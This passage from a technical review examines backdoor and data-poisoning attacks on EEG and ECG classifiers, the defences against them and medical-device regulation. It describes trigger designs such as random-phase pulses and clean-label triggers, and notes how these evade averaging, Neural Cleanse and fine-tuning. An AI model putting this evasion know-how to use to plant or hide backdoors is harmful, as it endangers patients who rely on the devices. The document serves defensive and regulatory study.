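One of the developer's programmers could achieve the same reach by hiding a rule in the software that returns "normal" whenever it detects a certain pattern. This would probably be more reliable than poisoning, but it would also be easier to find, because reviewers can read code, whereas a trained network contains no readable rule. Poisoning makes most sense for someone who can supply data but can't change the code, such as a volunteer, a clinic or a dataset publisher.

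### The cost of needing access twice

A backdoor attacker needs access to training and then, possibly years later, to a recording. The developer has to use the poisoned data, the backdoor has to survive any later retraining, and the finished model has to be deployed where the attacker can alter a recording. An attacker who uses an adversarial example needs access only to the recording, but also needs some knowledge of the model or its encoder.

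Some people can easily get the second kind of access. A patient with a handheld ECG recorder controls the electrodes, and a doctor or technician controls many patients' recordings. It is harder to tell which of them could also influence training.

A backdoor could plausibly help a doctor commit insurance fraud. Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who alters ECGs to fool an insurer's checking software and claim more money. If the insurer regularly retrained that software on the ECGs and diagnoses that doctors submit, the cardiologist would supply both the training data and the later recordings as part of normal work, without needing to break into any system. This scenario is hypothetical, and a large insurer might receive too many ECGs for one doctor's share to affect the software.

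*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* adds another possible motive, which is to bias a clinical trial. Someone running a trial might want to hide a drug's heart side effects. They would control the recordings, so if they also had the model, they could use adversarial examples without poisoning the training data. A backdoor would help mainly if they had contributed training data to a model they couldn't later inspect.

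A saboteur, such as a hostile state or a competitor, might manage to poison a widely used dataset, but would then have to get the trigger into many recordings. They could avoid needing access to those recordings by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as interference from a common type of machine. The imitation mains hum that researchers have used as an ECG trigger comes close to this. But the attacker would lose control over who was harmed and when, and ordinary testing would be more likely to expose the backdoor.

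An attack on a particular BCI user could be very harmful. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone with ALS who depends on a speller might be unable to correct a sentence that an attacker had changed. If the user gave up and stopped responding, doctors might conclude that the user could no longer communicate. Wu and colleagues discuss implants that detect an approaching seizure and stimulate the brain to stop it. False detections could drain the battery, and missed seizures could make the implant useless.

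Someone close enough to deliver a trigger to one person's electrodes could often do harm more simply, by jamming the signal or loosening an electrode. A backdoor is worth the extra effort only if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, or wants the failure to look like an ordinary mistake. The attacker must also plan it before the victim's model has been trained, so it doesn't suit someone acting on a sudden personal grudge.

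### Real cases

The EEG and ECG backdoors described here are all research experiments. The closest real cases that Bagley and colleagues describe involve other equipment. Intelligence agencies intercepted network devices in transit and added monitoring hardware, and a variant of a widely used contactless access card contained a secret way to bypass its protections. These cases show that some attackers will tamper with products long before exploiting them, but neither involved poisoned training data or a medical model.

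The financial motive also has precedent. Chen and colleagues cite a news report about a cardiologist convicted in a billing scam, though they don't suggest that the scam involved altered ECGs or AI.

A successful backdoor attack might be hard to recognise. A hospital could mistake it for one of the model's ordinary errors, and staff would have little reason to suspect the training data unless the same pattern kept appearing in the misread recordings.

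## Can a backdoor in an EEG or ECG model be found or removed?

The options depend on what the defender can access. A developer with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Someone who downloaded a finished model can only test or repair it, and a hospital with a sealed device may be able to inspect only the incoming recordings. Few researchers have tested defences on brain or heart signals. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that forecast time series, describes this area as largely unexplored. Most well-known methods come from research on images.

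### Checking traces and labels

Looking at the traces is the easiest check, but probably not a good one. Jiang and colleagues describe a poisoned motor imagery trial as almost identical to the original.

Checking labels works better when a specialist can read the right answer from the trace. If 5% of the ECGs in a dataset have false labels, a cardiologist who re-reads 60 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. Untampered datasets also contain mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning, but several wrong labels that all assign the same class would be suspicious. The check can't detect clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned recordings have correct labels.

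For most BCIs, a person can't check a label by looking at the trace. The trace doesn't show which hand someone imagined moving, for example, so the label comes from a log of the prompts, which a dishonest supplier could also falsify. A developer could train a model and look for trials where its prediction differs from the label. But a model that is right 66% of the time would mislabel about 935 of the 2,750 clean error-feedback trials in the 2023 pulse experiments, compared with only about 137 poisoned trials.

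Counting each person's labels would have worked much better. In those experiments, Meng and colleagues added only poisoned trials from the attacker's volunteer, so every trial from that person was labeled "good feedback". A real attacker could hide this pattern by including some of the volunteer's clean trials.

### Averaging the recordings

Averaging EEG trials can reveal a fixed trigger, because the trigger stays the same while the background varies. Averaging *N* trials divides the unrelated background by about √*N*, but a pulse at the same position in every trial keeps its full height. Jiang and colleagues mention this risk of detection as a reason for an attacker to poison few samples.

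The 2023 motor imagery experiment shows why a random phase weakens the method. The training set had 1,008 clean "right hand" trials and 202 poisoned ones with that label. The strongest pulse had a height of half the signal's standard deviation. Each pulse lasted for 0.1 of a period, and the random delay ranged over 0.8 of a period, so for most time points only one in eight poisoned trials (0.1/0.8) had a pulse.

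| Trials averaged | Background left | Pulse left, same start in each trial | Pulse left, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 202 poisoned trials | 0.070σ | 0.500σ | 0.063σ |
| All 1,210 "right hand" trials | 0.029σ | 0.083σ | 0.010σ |

The defender doesn't know which trials contain poison, so the second row is the realistic one. A pulse with a fixed start would be almost three times as large as the remaining background. With a random start, it is only about a third as large, and spread into a nearly constant offset that a filter would remove. (These figures ignore filtering and any brain response that the trials share.)

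A defender can get around this by averaging the strength of each frequency instead of the signal itself. Delaying a wave doesn't change its strength, so a pulse that repeats every 0.2 seconds adds power at 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on whatever its phase. This has a good chance of working, since *Professor X* reports that the pulse significantly changes the frequency content of EEG.

The clean-label trigger in *Professor X* takes its frequency content from real EEG, so it should be harder to find this way. But the attack moves the strengths of the chosen frequencies 80% of the way towards those of one fixed recording, so they vary only a fifth as much among the poisoned samples as they would naturally. A defender could look for groups of recordings that are unusually similar at certain frequencies, though this is an untested suggestion.

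### Using a trained model to find the poison

Dong and colleagues found that samples containing the trigger produced stronger responses than clean ones inside a backdoored time-series classifier, especially in its later layers. Their defence measures this response for every sample and sets aside the 5% with the strongest responses. It then trains the model further to unlearn the pattern in those samples while keeping what it learned from the rest. They report that setting aside 5% worked when 10% of the data contained the trigger, so the defence doesn't have to find every poisoned sample.

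The method could do more harm in medicine. It sets aside 5% of the samples even if none contains a trigger, and the strongest responses might come from recordings of seizures or rare arrhythmias. Unlearning those recordings would make the model worse at detecting the conditions for which accuracy matters most.

A developer can also try to make the trigger harder to learn by training on altered copies of the data. Jiang and colleagues tried this on EEG by adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels. These changes generally gave no significant protection. Frequency shifting lowered DeepCNN's attack success rate (ASR) on P300 from 79.0% to 48.6% when the attacker chose the poisoned trials at random, but adding noise raised ShallowCNN's from 31.8% to 56.6%. Jiang and colleagues trained on the altered copies together with the original data, so the training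 data still contained the unaltered trigger.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

A person who receives a finished model can fine-tune it, or train it further, on data they trust. Meng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 10% of the test samples, or about 34 trials per person for error feedback, 58 for motor imagery and 330 for P300. Fine-tuning improved the balanced classification accuracy and lowered the attack success rate, but did not block the attack completely.

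A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data because that data doesn't contain the trigger, so the training never directly corrects the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change weights that it depends on.

In a test by Jiang and colleagues, the defender had more data, with labels for 20% of the new user's trials, and fine-tuned every layer of the model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning when 5% of the source data was poisoned.

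| Network and dataset | Clean trials for fine-tuning | Poisoned trials chosen at random | Smallest model change plus diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, P300 | about 660 | 83.2% → 11.0% | 93.2% → 21.9% |
| EEGNet, error feedback | 68 | 78.1% → 61.4% | 94.0% → 80.1% |
| EEGNet, motor imagery 1 | about 29 | 96.6% → 72.7% | 98.9% → 90.4% |
| EEGNet, motor imagery 2 | 40 | 73.4% → 45.6% | 84.8% → 82.3% |
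| DeepCNN, P300 | about 660 | 79.0% → 15.3% | 92.9% → 12.1% |
| DeepCNN, error feedback | 68 | 75.8% → 36.5% | 92.4% → 73.4% |
| DeepCNN, motor imagery 1 | about 29 | 61.6% → 12.8% | 85.2% → 39.0% |
| DeepCNN, motor imagery 2 | 40 | 56.1% → 7.8% | 85.0% → 50.2% |

Both studies found that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor without reliably removing it. The high ASRs that remain in the table depend heavily on how the attacker chose trials, which Meng and colleagues did at random. When Jiang and colleagues also chose at random, EEGNet's average ASR after fine-tuning was 47.7%, compared with 68.7% for the strategy in the last column. The two studies also used different pulses and preprocessing, so comparing them doesn't show how much a larger share of clean data helps.

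Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning worked well on P300 and the first motor imagery dataset because their pulses were small there and easier to mask. That doesn't explain why EEGNet's attack success rate stayed mostly intact after fine-tuning on the motor imagery data. The amount of clean data may matter more, since 20% of a person's trials is about 660 for P300 and at most 68 for the other datasets.

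Jiang and colleagues also cite image studies in which retraining the whole network on clean data removed the backdoor almost completely, and one in which retraining only the last layer did not remove it. Their own EEG results are less encouraging than the whole-network image results.

In forecasting models, removing a backdoor can take much more clean data. *BadTime* tested three defences on models for electrical equipment and weather data. A considerable part of the backdoor survived when the defender had 5% or 10% of the training data, and the defences removed it almost entirely only with 50%, the largest amount tested. They barely changed the forecasts on clean data, so the defender could not tell from ordinary performance whether the backdoor was gone.

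### Removing part of the network

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. In a common version called fine-pruning, the defender runs clean data through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes what is left. A neuron that is barely active on clean data may activate on the trigger. Wang and colleagues anticipated this defense in their 2020 ECG attack and avoided the least active neurons.

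In 2023, Meng and colleagues tried stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off 10% of the activations in each layer but is more likely to keep the large ones. This lowered the attack success rate without extra data, but it also slightly reduced the balanced classification accuracy.

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed test on EEG. In 2025, they compared several defences against backdoors in four networks, each trained on three motor imagery datasets. These are the averages over all 12 combinations:

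| Defence | Accuracy on clean data | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 52.3% | 55.7% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 81.1% | 7.2% |

Fine-pruning badly damaged the models. On the two datasets that clearly have two classes, average accuracy and ASR were both close to 50%, which is what random guessing would give, so the lower ASR is not evidence that fine-pruning found the backdoor.

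Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy for Li and colleagues, although it raised accuracy for Meng and colleagues and usually did so for Jiang and colleagues. In those two studies, fine-tuning also calibrated the model to a person absent from the original training data. Li and colleagues started with more accurate models, which had less room to improve and could overfit a small set of clean trials.

One method estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the attack, using the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players in a game. Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, A and B. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10% with neither group active, 60% with only A, 20% with only B and 90% with both. Activating A raises the ASR by 50 points when B is inactive and 70 when B is active, so A's share is the average, 60 points. B's share, calculated the same way, is 20 points.

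An exact calculation for every neuron would take far too long, so Li and colleagues divide the network into 4 large groups and again into 16 smaller ones. They multiply each weight by the two resulting scores and remove the weights with the highest results. They then fine-tune the network with the removed weights held at zero, measure accuracy and attack success rate again, and prune more if the balance between the two isn't good enough.

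To measure the attack success rate, the defender must already have recordings that contain the trigger. This is a serious limitation, because a developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what its trigger looks like. The method can therefore repair a model only after someone has found the trigger by other means.

The ASR left after pruning also varied with the attack, from about 5% to 29% across pulses and two other triggers at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. For one network attacked with pulses at a 5% poisoning rate, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.7%.

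### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from image research, tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any input to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. To score each class, the method takes the distance between its pattern's size and the median size, then divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A score above 2 counts as a warning.

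This score can't work with two classes because both pattern sizes are equally far from the median. Each class scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, no matter how small one of the patterns is. Most of the EEG models discussed here have two classes, so a defender would have to compare pattern sizes with those of similar clean models instead. A separate backdoor for every class, as in *Professor X*, could also defeat the comparison between classes because none would stand out.

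Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is a patch that works on any input, as *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) points out. A pulse train works on many inputs, but it is spread over the whole trial and often every channel, so a search for a pattern that covers few data points might miss it. A spatial filter or a blend of frequencies changes each recording differently, so there is no fixed waveform to recover.

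Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), it flagged a clean face-recognition model because the model scored above 2. This evidence comes only from images.

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, describe a search that needs only a few clean samples and the ability to run the model. It suits a developer who has bought a sealed model:

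1. The defender chooses a general template for the trigger, such as a small patch of unknown size, position and pattern.
2. The search starts with a random trigger that fits the template and measures how well it works on the clean samples. It uses a smoothed version of the ASR, because the ordinary ASR doesn't change until a sample switches class.
3. It makes a small random change to the trigger and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make the score worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger.
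4. If the search ends with a trigger that works on nearly every sample, the defender treats the model as backdoored.

Popovic and colleagues designed their templates for images, but the approach looks promising for the EEG pulse. A template would need only a period, a duty cycle and a height. The backdoored models in the 2023 experiments often responded to pulses that didn't match the ones in training, so a coarse search could be enough. Ten periods, three duty cycles and four heights make 120 combinations. Testing each on 100 clean trials takes 12,000 runs, which is little computation for a network as small as EEGNet. The defender would also have to test the pulses on a clean model for comparison. The search would miss any trigger that didn't fit the template.

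No one seems to have published a test of this kind of search on an ECG model or on the EEG pulse. The closest work that *TimeGuard* mentions is a competition to reconstruct fixed triggers in forecasting models for space applications. *Professor X* says its EEG attack "easily bypasses existing backdoor defenses", and the defences it describes include Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. That claim covers only one clean-label attack, and a simpler trigger may be easier to find.

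### Checking each incoming recording

A hospital that can't inspect the model can still check the recordings that go into it. STRIP, another method from image research, mixes the incoming recording with several clean ones and runs the model on each mixture. The predictions should vary if the recording is ordinary, but stay on the target class if it contains a trigger.

Averaging two recordings halves the size of the trigger. The P300 backdoor tolerated a 2.5-fold range of pulse sizes, so it might well still work at half size, which would let STRIP detect it. But STRIP depends on the model's predictions, which are unreliable in many EEG tasks even without an attack. Image researchers have also found ways to evade STRIP. The 2023 image attack gave each image its own trigger, and the 2022 study proposes making the model less confident about triggered images.

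Artifact detection flags signals that a body is unlikely to produce. A pulse that repeats at exact intervals is one example, but some patients' recordings contain similar signals. Pacemakers often leave brief, regular spikes in an ECG, and critically ill patients can have sharp EEG waves that recur about once a second. A detector would have to distinguish these patterns from a backdoor trigger, or it would reject recordings from some of the sickest patients.

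In a 12-lead ECG, software can check that lead II equals the sum of leads I and III, apart from small rounding errors. This takes very little computation and would catch careless edits to a finished file, but not a signal that entered through an electrode. The check can't be used on a single-lead recording.

A similar check is possible for bipolar EEG. In a common layout, two chains of channels run by different routes from the same electrode on the forehead to the same electrode at the back of the head, so the voltages along each chain must add up to the same total. If the hospital had the data from before any channel-by-channel rescaling, this check would probably expose the attack on seizure recordings in *Professor X*, because the attack's changes didn't have to agree across channels. An attacker who knew about the check could design changes that passed it.

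Looser checks, such as comparing each channel with its neighbours, are riskier because disease can also be local. A heart attack may change only some ECG leads, and a seizure may begin in one part of the brain.

### Detecting interference

Because interference can imitate a body signal, equipment might need to detect the interference itself. A spare wire that runs beside the electrode leads without touching the patient could pick up a transmitted signal but very little of the EEG or ECG. If the same pulses appeared in both the wire and the recording, they probably came from outside the body. Bagley and colleagues recommend layered defences that include shielding, as well as sensors that stop a device when they detect abnormal electromagnetic conditions. They base this on general hardware security, not on tests with EEG triggers.

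In *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks*, Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021) simulated false P300 signals and noise attacks on a BCI. The standard classifiers they tested could not detect the attacks, so they proposed a separate countermeasure. A backdoored BCI would also need a check outside the classifier, although this study did not cover backdoors.

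When attacks are rare, even a very accurate check can reject mostly good recordings. If a check caught every triggered ECG but wrongly rejected 1% of good ones, a hospital that records 500 ECGs a day would have to repeat or review about five a day, or roughly 1,800 a year, even if nobody ever attacked it. Repeating a short ECG is usually a small inconvenience, but if a monitor discards the recording of a seizure, that seizure can't be recorded again.

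Stopping the device can also be harmful. A person who depends on a BCI speller would lose the ability to communicate whenever the detector raised a false alarm. An attacker could shut the speller down by transmitting enough interference to set off the detector.

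## What do these attacks mean for medical device assurance?

The maker of a diagnostic device has to show that it is safe and works as intended before selling it. For a classifier, much of the evidence comes from clinical validation, in which the maker runs the model on recordings not used in its training and compares its answers with a specialist's. Validation gives good evidence of how the model performs on ordinary recordings, but it can easily miss a backdoor.

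Suppose an arrhythmia detector makes no errors on 3,000 clean recordings. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A perfect score on the test lets the maker be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, but only for recordings like those tested. The test included no recordings with a trigger, so it gives no upper bound on the error rate for them, and a model that misread every triggered recording would still get a perfect score.

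More clean recordings would lower the 0.1% bound without changing this. A few recordings with the right trigger would be much more useful. If the model's answer stayed correct on all of 60 such recordings, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 5% on that trigger's attack success rate (ASR). But the maker would have to guess the trigger, and the bound wouldn't apply to a pulse of another shape or strength.

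*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the same reason why testing is so unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

The source of the test recordings also affects whether a test can reveal a backdoor. Suppose the maker splits one poisoned dataset into training and test sets, and 5% of the recordings have the trigger and a false "normal" label. About 150 of 3,000 test recordings are then poisoned. The backdoored model classifies nearly all of them as normal, which matches their false labels, so it can look more accurate than a clean model. Recordings from a separate source avoid this distortion but won't contain the trigger. The test would reveal the backdoor only if the poisoned recordings stayed in it and specialists relabelled them. The model would then make up to 150 errors, all of them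 abnormal recordings classified as normal.

### US rules

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices" that need a submission to the FDA before they go on sale. A cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with Bluetooth or even a USB port counts as able to connect, whether or not its maker meant it to go online.

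The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must also issue updates on a regular cycle, fix critical flaws as soon as possible, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

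These duties suit flaws in code better than backdoors in models. A maker could complete the bill of materials without naming its training recordings, because recordings aren't software. It is less clear whether a downloaded model counts as a component, since it is mostly a file of numbers. A backdoor is also harder to fix than a flaw in code, because the network has no faulty line to patch. The maker would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier one, and then validate it again.

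The guidance, which is not binding, covers more devices than section 524B does. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to verify that information, including a device's input data, comes from a trusted source and has not changed in transit. For an ECG, this verification can start only after the converter has turned the voltage into numbers, so a trigger that entered at an electrode would already be part of the recording and would pass the check.

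The FDA covers poisoned training data in a separate draft document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued in January 2025. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The FDA gave the document a lower priority in fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

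In the draft, the FDA lists data poisoning among AI risks and names medical diagnosis as an area where it could do harm. The FDA mentions backdoors separately, as a way to trigger biased behaviour, and warns about pre-trained models that already contain biases. It suggests countering poisoning by authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies and checking files with cryptographic hashes. It also suggests adversarial training, which usually means training a model on inputs altered to fool it.

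The FDA also recommends penetration testing and fuzz testing, but neither is likely to find a backdoor. Penetration testers try to break into the system, but an attacker who poisons a public dataset doesn't have to break in. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed input, and a recording with a small pulse in it isn't malformed. The FDA proposes secure multi-party computation as one defence against forged data, but this technique could make poisoning harder to find. It lets hospitals train a model together without revealing their recordings to each other, so it also hides a dishonest hospital's poisoned recordings.

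The FDA recommends validating models on independent test data and reporting results separately by factors such as sex, age, hospital and recording equipment. These results could reveal that a model works badly for some patients. They could also reveal a backdoor if one hospital's equipment happened to produce the trigger. Otherwise, the maker wouldn't know to test triggered recordings as a separate group.

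FDA reviewers may already be asking for more than the published documents suggest. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports that the agency is asking dramatically more questions about data poisoning and other AI-specific risks, even for products that don't connect to the internet. It links the increase to the draft and to an industry report that the FDA recognises, AAMI CR515:2025. The firm gives no figures, but its account suggests that makers would be unwise to wait for the final guidance.

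### EU rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and to protect devices against unauthorised access as far as possible. The regulation doesn't mention data poisoning. Its general duty to manage risks could cover a poisoned dataset, but access controls don't help when developers download the poisoned data themselves.

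Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data (data poisoning), manipulation of pre-trained components (model poisoning) and adversarial examples. This covers the main ways researchers have planted backdoors in ECG models. But the article doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum attack success rate, so technical standards and the organisations that assess devices will largely determine how much a manufacturer has to do.

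Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. CMS, another law firm, lists medical devices among those products.

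The Council of the European Union says the AI Act will apply alongside existing product laws, so it will not replace the device rules on that date. That could still change under a revision of the device rules that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the revision would make those rules the primary framework for medical AI. The AI Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, so a detector that goes on sale before August 2028 may not have to meet Article 15 until its maker significantly changes the design.

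### Why interference tests don't settle the matter

IEC 60601-1-2 is the international standard for electromagnetic disturbances in medical electrical equipment. Before testing, the manufacturer decides which functions the device must keep for patients to be safe and how much interference those functions can tolerate. A test laboratory then exposes the device to common disturbances, including static discharges, radio fields, bursts and surges on its cables, and dips in the mains supply. The device passes if it stays within the manufacturer's limits.

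The test disturbances represent the interference a device is likely to encounter near phones, motors and other hospital equipment. The tests don't include a search for patterns that a classifier may have learned. In the standard radio test, for example, the radio wave's strength normally rises and falls 1,000 times a second. If a flaw in an amplifier turned this into a false 1,000 Hz signal, ordinary ECG filters would remove it, but they would leave a false signal of five pulses a second in the recording. Manufacturers can test other rates if their risk analysis calls for it, but they would need a reason to choose the one an attacker would use.

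A weak trigger could also stay within the limits on interference. Suppose a manufacturer allows interference to add up to 50 microvolts to an ECG because this is too little to hide the waves a doctor needs to see. A pulse of 20 microvolts is then acceptable, which is probably right for a human reader, but a backdoored classifier might still respond to it.

The heartbeat that engineers use in the test also matters. If they simulate a normal rhythm, a trigger for the answer "normal" doesn't change the classifier's answer. A simulated arrhythmia could expose the backdoor, but only if the engineers check the classifier's answer as well as the trace. A manufacturer that later retrains the model without changing the circuits has no obvious reason to repeat the test, although the new model may respond to patterns that the old one ignored.

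Passing the immunity test still has some value for security, because good immunity weakens any signal from outside, so an attacker needs more power or has to get closer. But the test doesn't show how the classifier treats the part of the signal that gets through.

### An assurance case for an arrhythmia detector

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for its purpose. Its writers start with an overall claim, divide it into smaller ones and give the evidence for each, along with the doubts that remain.

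An invented example is a handheld recorder that sorts 30-second, single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF), other rhythm and noise. Its developer downloaded a public model pre-trained on ECGs, then fine-tuned it on labelled recordings from several hospitals. The developer's overall claim is that nobody can hide a patient's AF by adding a pattern to the recording.

#### Where the data and model came from

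The developer records the source and version of the pre-trained model and of every dataset, along with a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Wang and colleagues' 2020 attack depended on republishing an altered copy of a public model, which a comparison with the original publisher's hash would expose. Checking the hashes again during development would show whether malware had changed the stored recordings, the scenario Chang and colleagues considered.

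A hash can't show that a file was sound when it was hashed. Berghoff and colleagues point out that even a trustworthy source may have been attacked before releasing its data. They recommend protecting data and intermediate results throughout development, and checking random samples of labels supplied by outsiders. They also note that accidental mislabelling can affect up to 30% of a dataset, and in data that poor, a 5% poisoning rate could easily pass for accidental error.

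#### Signed updates

The developer signs each version of the software with a private cryptographic key, and the recorder rejects any version without a valid signature. Bagley and colleagues recommend signatures for firmware, the low-level software in a device, because a backdoor there can survive a factory reset. The signature must also cover the model's weights, because otherwise an attacker could replace the model without changing the program.

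In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA warns device makers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks to detect tampering. These checksums detect accidental errors, such as those from electrical noise, but anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum to match.

Signatures protect against an attacker who tries to replace a sound model with a backdoored one on its way to the user. They do not help if the developer unknowingly signs a model that already has a backdoor, or if an insider with access to the signing key signs an altered one.

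#### Trigger tests through the electrodes

The developer plays known atrial fibrillation (AF) recordings into the recorder through its electrodes, with and without candidate triggers, and compares the model's outputs. As a control, the developer runs the same test on a second model it trained without the public model or the hospitals' data. If a trigger pulse changes the result from AF to "normal" only in the product's model, the developer should suspect a backdoor.

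Testers could run a coarse search for triggers in five hours by playing five 30-second AF recordings with each of 120 pulses, which would cover different combinations of period, duty cycle and height. If a trigger worked 60% of the time, independently on each recording, it would fail on all five only 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

Searching stored files is much faster than the physical test and can cover far more patterns. The developer should run it anyway, because an attacker might edit a file to include a pattern that the amplifier would have removed. Only the physical test can then show which of the suspicious patterns get through this particular recorder.

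These tests answer fixed triggers of the kinds the developer thought to include, but not triggers that change with the recording.

#### A fallback for suspicious signals

When a signal looks wrong, the recorder can withhold its automatic answer, show the trace and ask the user to try again or send the recording to a doctor. It must not report "normal" by default. The program that decides whether to withhold the answer should be separate from the classifier, because a backdoored classifier could label a suspicious recording "normal" instead of "noise".

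Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between heartbeats irregular, so a short conventional program can check the classifier by finding the beats and measuring the intervals, without any training data. If the classifier outputs "normal" while the intervals vary widely, the recorder withholds the result. The attacker would then need a pattern that also made the intervals look regular. Berghoff and colleagues recommend considering whether a task can be split into smaller parts, partly because simpler modules may be easier for people to interpret and monitor.

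The interval check would work even against some triggers too faint to look suspicious. But it wouldn't help with arrhythmias that have a regular rhythm, and extra beats in otherwise healthy people would cause false alarms.

#### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring may reveal a backdoor that the developer missed, but only if the attacker uses it often or someone examines individual recordings. Suppose users send in 15,000 recordings a month, about 1,500 of them with atrial fibrillation (AF), and an attacker uses a backdoor to make the model miss 15 of those. The monthly number of AF recordings would typically vary by about 37 in either direction by chance (one standard deviation), so a drop of 15 would not stand out.

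If cardiologists re-read a random 2% of the "normal" results, they would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of seeing at least one of the 15 hidden cases. Even then, a single missed case would look like an ordinary error. Keeping the raw recordings would let investigators search all of them for a pattern once they suspected one.

In the US, a maker might not have to submit a plan for this kind of monitoring. In its draft, the FDA says it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k), the submission for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Section 524B does require a plan for monitoring security vulnerabilities, but a maker could satisfy that by following reports of software flaws, without re-reading any ECGs.

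#### How far the measures add up

The measures can fail for the same reason, so multiplying their individual chances of failure would not give the chance that they all fail. If the original publisher unknowingly distributed a poisoned pre-trained model, the hash would match and the developer's signature would be valid, so neither would reveal the attack. The trigger tests and the interval check would then have to catch it. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, because an attacker who knows about a defence can often find a way around it.

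A useful assurance case would therefore make only limited claims. The developer could reasonably claim that testing found no response to a stated set of pulses at stated strengths, and that the device has an independent check for irregular rhythms. The evidence would not support a claim that the model has no backdoor.

### Retraining after approval

An AI device can change after a regulator has reviewed it. In the US, a maker can use a predetermined change control plan to set out how it will modify a model and test the result. *FDA final guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a maker with an authorised plan can update its model without a new application for each change the plan covers.

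Updates can improve a model's accuracy and correct its faults, but each round of retraining also gives attackers a new opportunity to poison it. The risk is greatest if the maker collects recordings from customers, because a clinic could then supply training data for a model it later uses.

Current US guidance could lead a device maker to underestimate this risk. The FDA asks for less documentation for changes it considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity as they were. Retraining on poisoned data could fit that description, since it may change only the model's weights. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but that doesn't cover a backdoor nobody has detected.

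A maker could limit how much of the new training data any one clinic supplies, but a safe limit is hard to set. A 1% limit might have stopped the cosine trigger that Chang and colleagues used on ECGs, which failed at that rate, but not the EEG pulse, which usually worked at 1% on the P300 data. Several clinics working together, or one attacker with several accounts, could also get around the limit.

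The maker can use the previous version of the model as a control by running the old and new versions on the same recordings, with and without candidate triggers, and looking for patterns that affect only the new one. This would detect a backdoor introduced by the latest data if the test included a similar trigger, but it would miss one that both versions inherited from the original pre-trained model. Before every release, a change control plan could require this comparison and a clinician's check of a sample of the new labels.

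### Consumer headsets

Section 524B applies when a maker submits a device to the FDA. Companies that sell EEG headsets for relaxation or concentration often don't have to make a submission, because the FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements on low-risk wellness products. Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose for which the maker sells the product. Two headsets with the same electrodes and classifier could therefore be regulated differently, one as a medical device and the other as a consumer product.

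Other laws cover some of these products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets general security requirements for connected products, and its main obligations are due to apply from December 2027. A headset that infers emotions might also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, while one that only scores concentration might not. According to Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields that include biometrics, apply from 2 December 2027.

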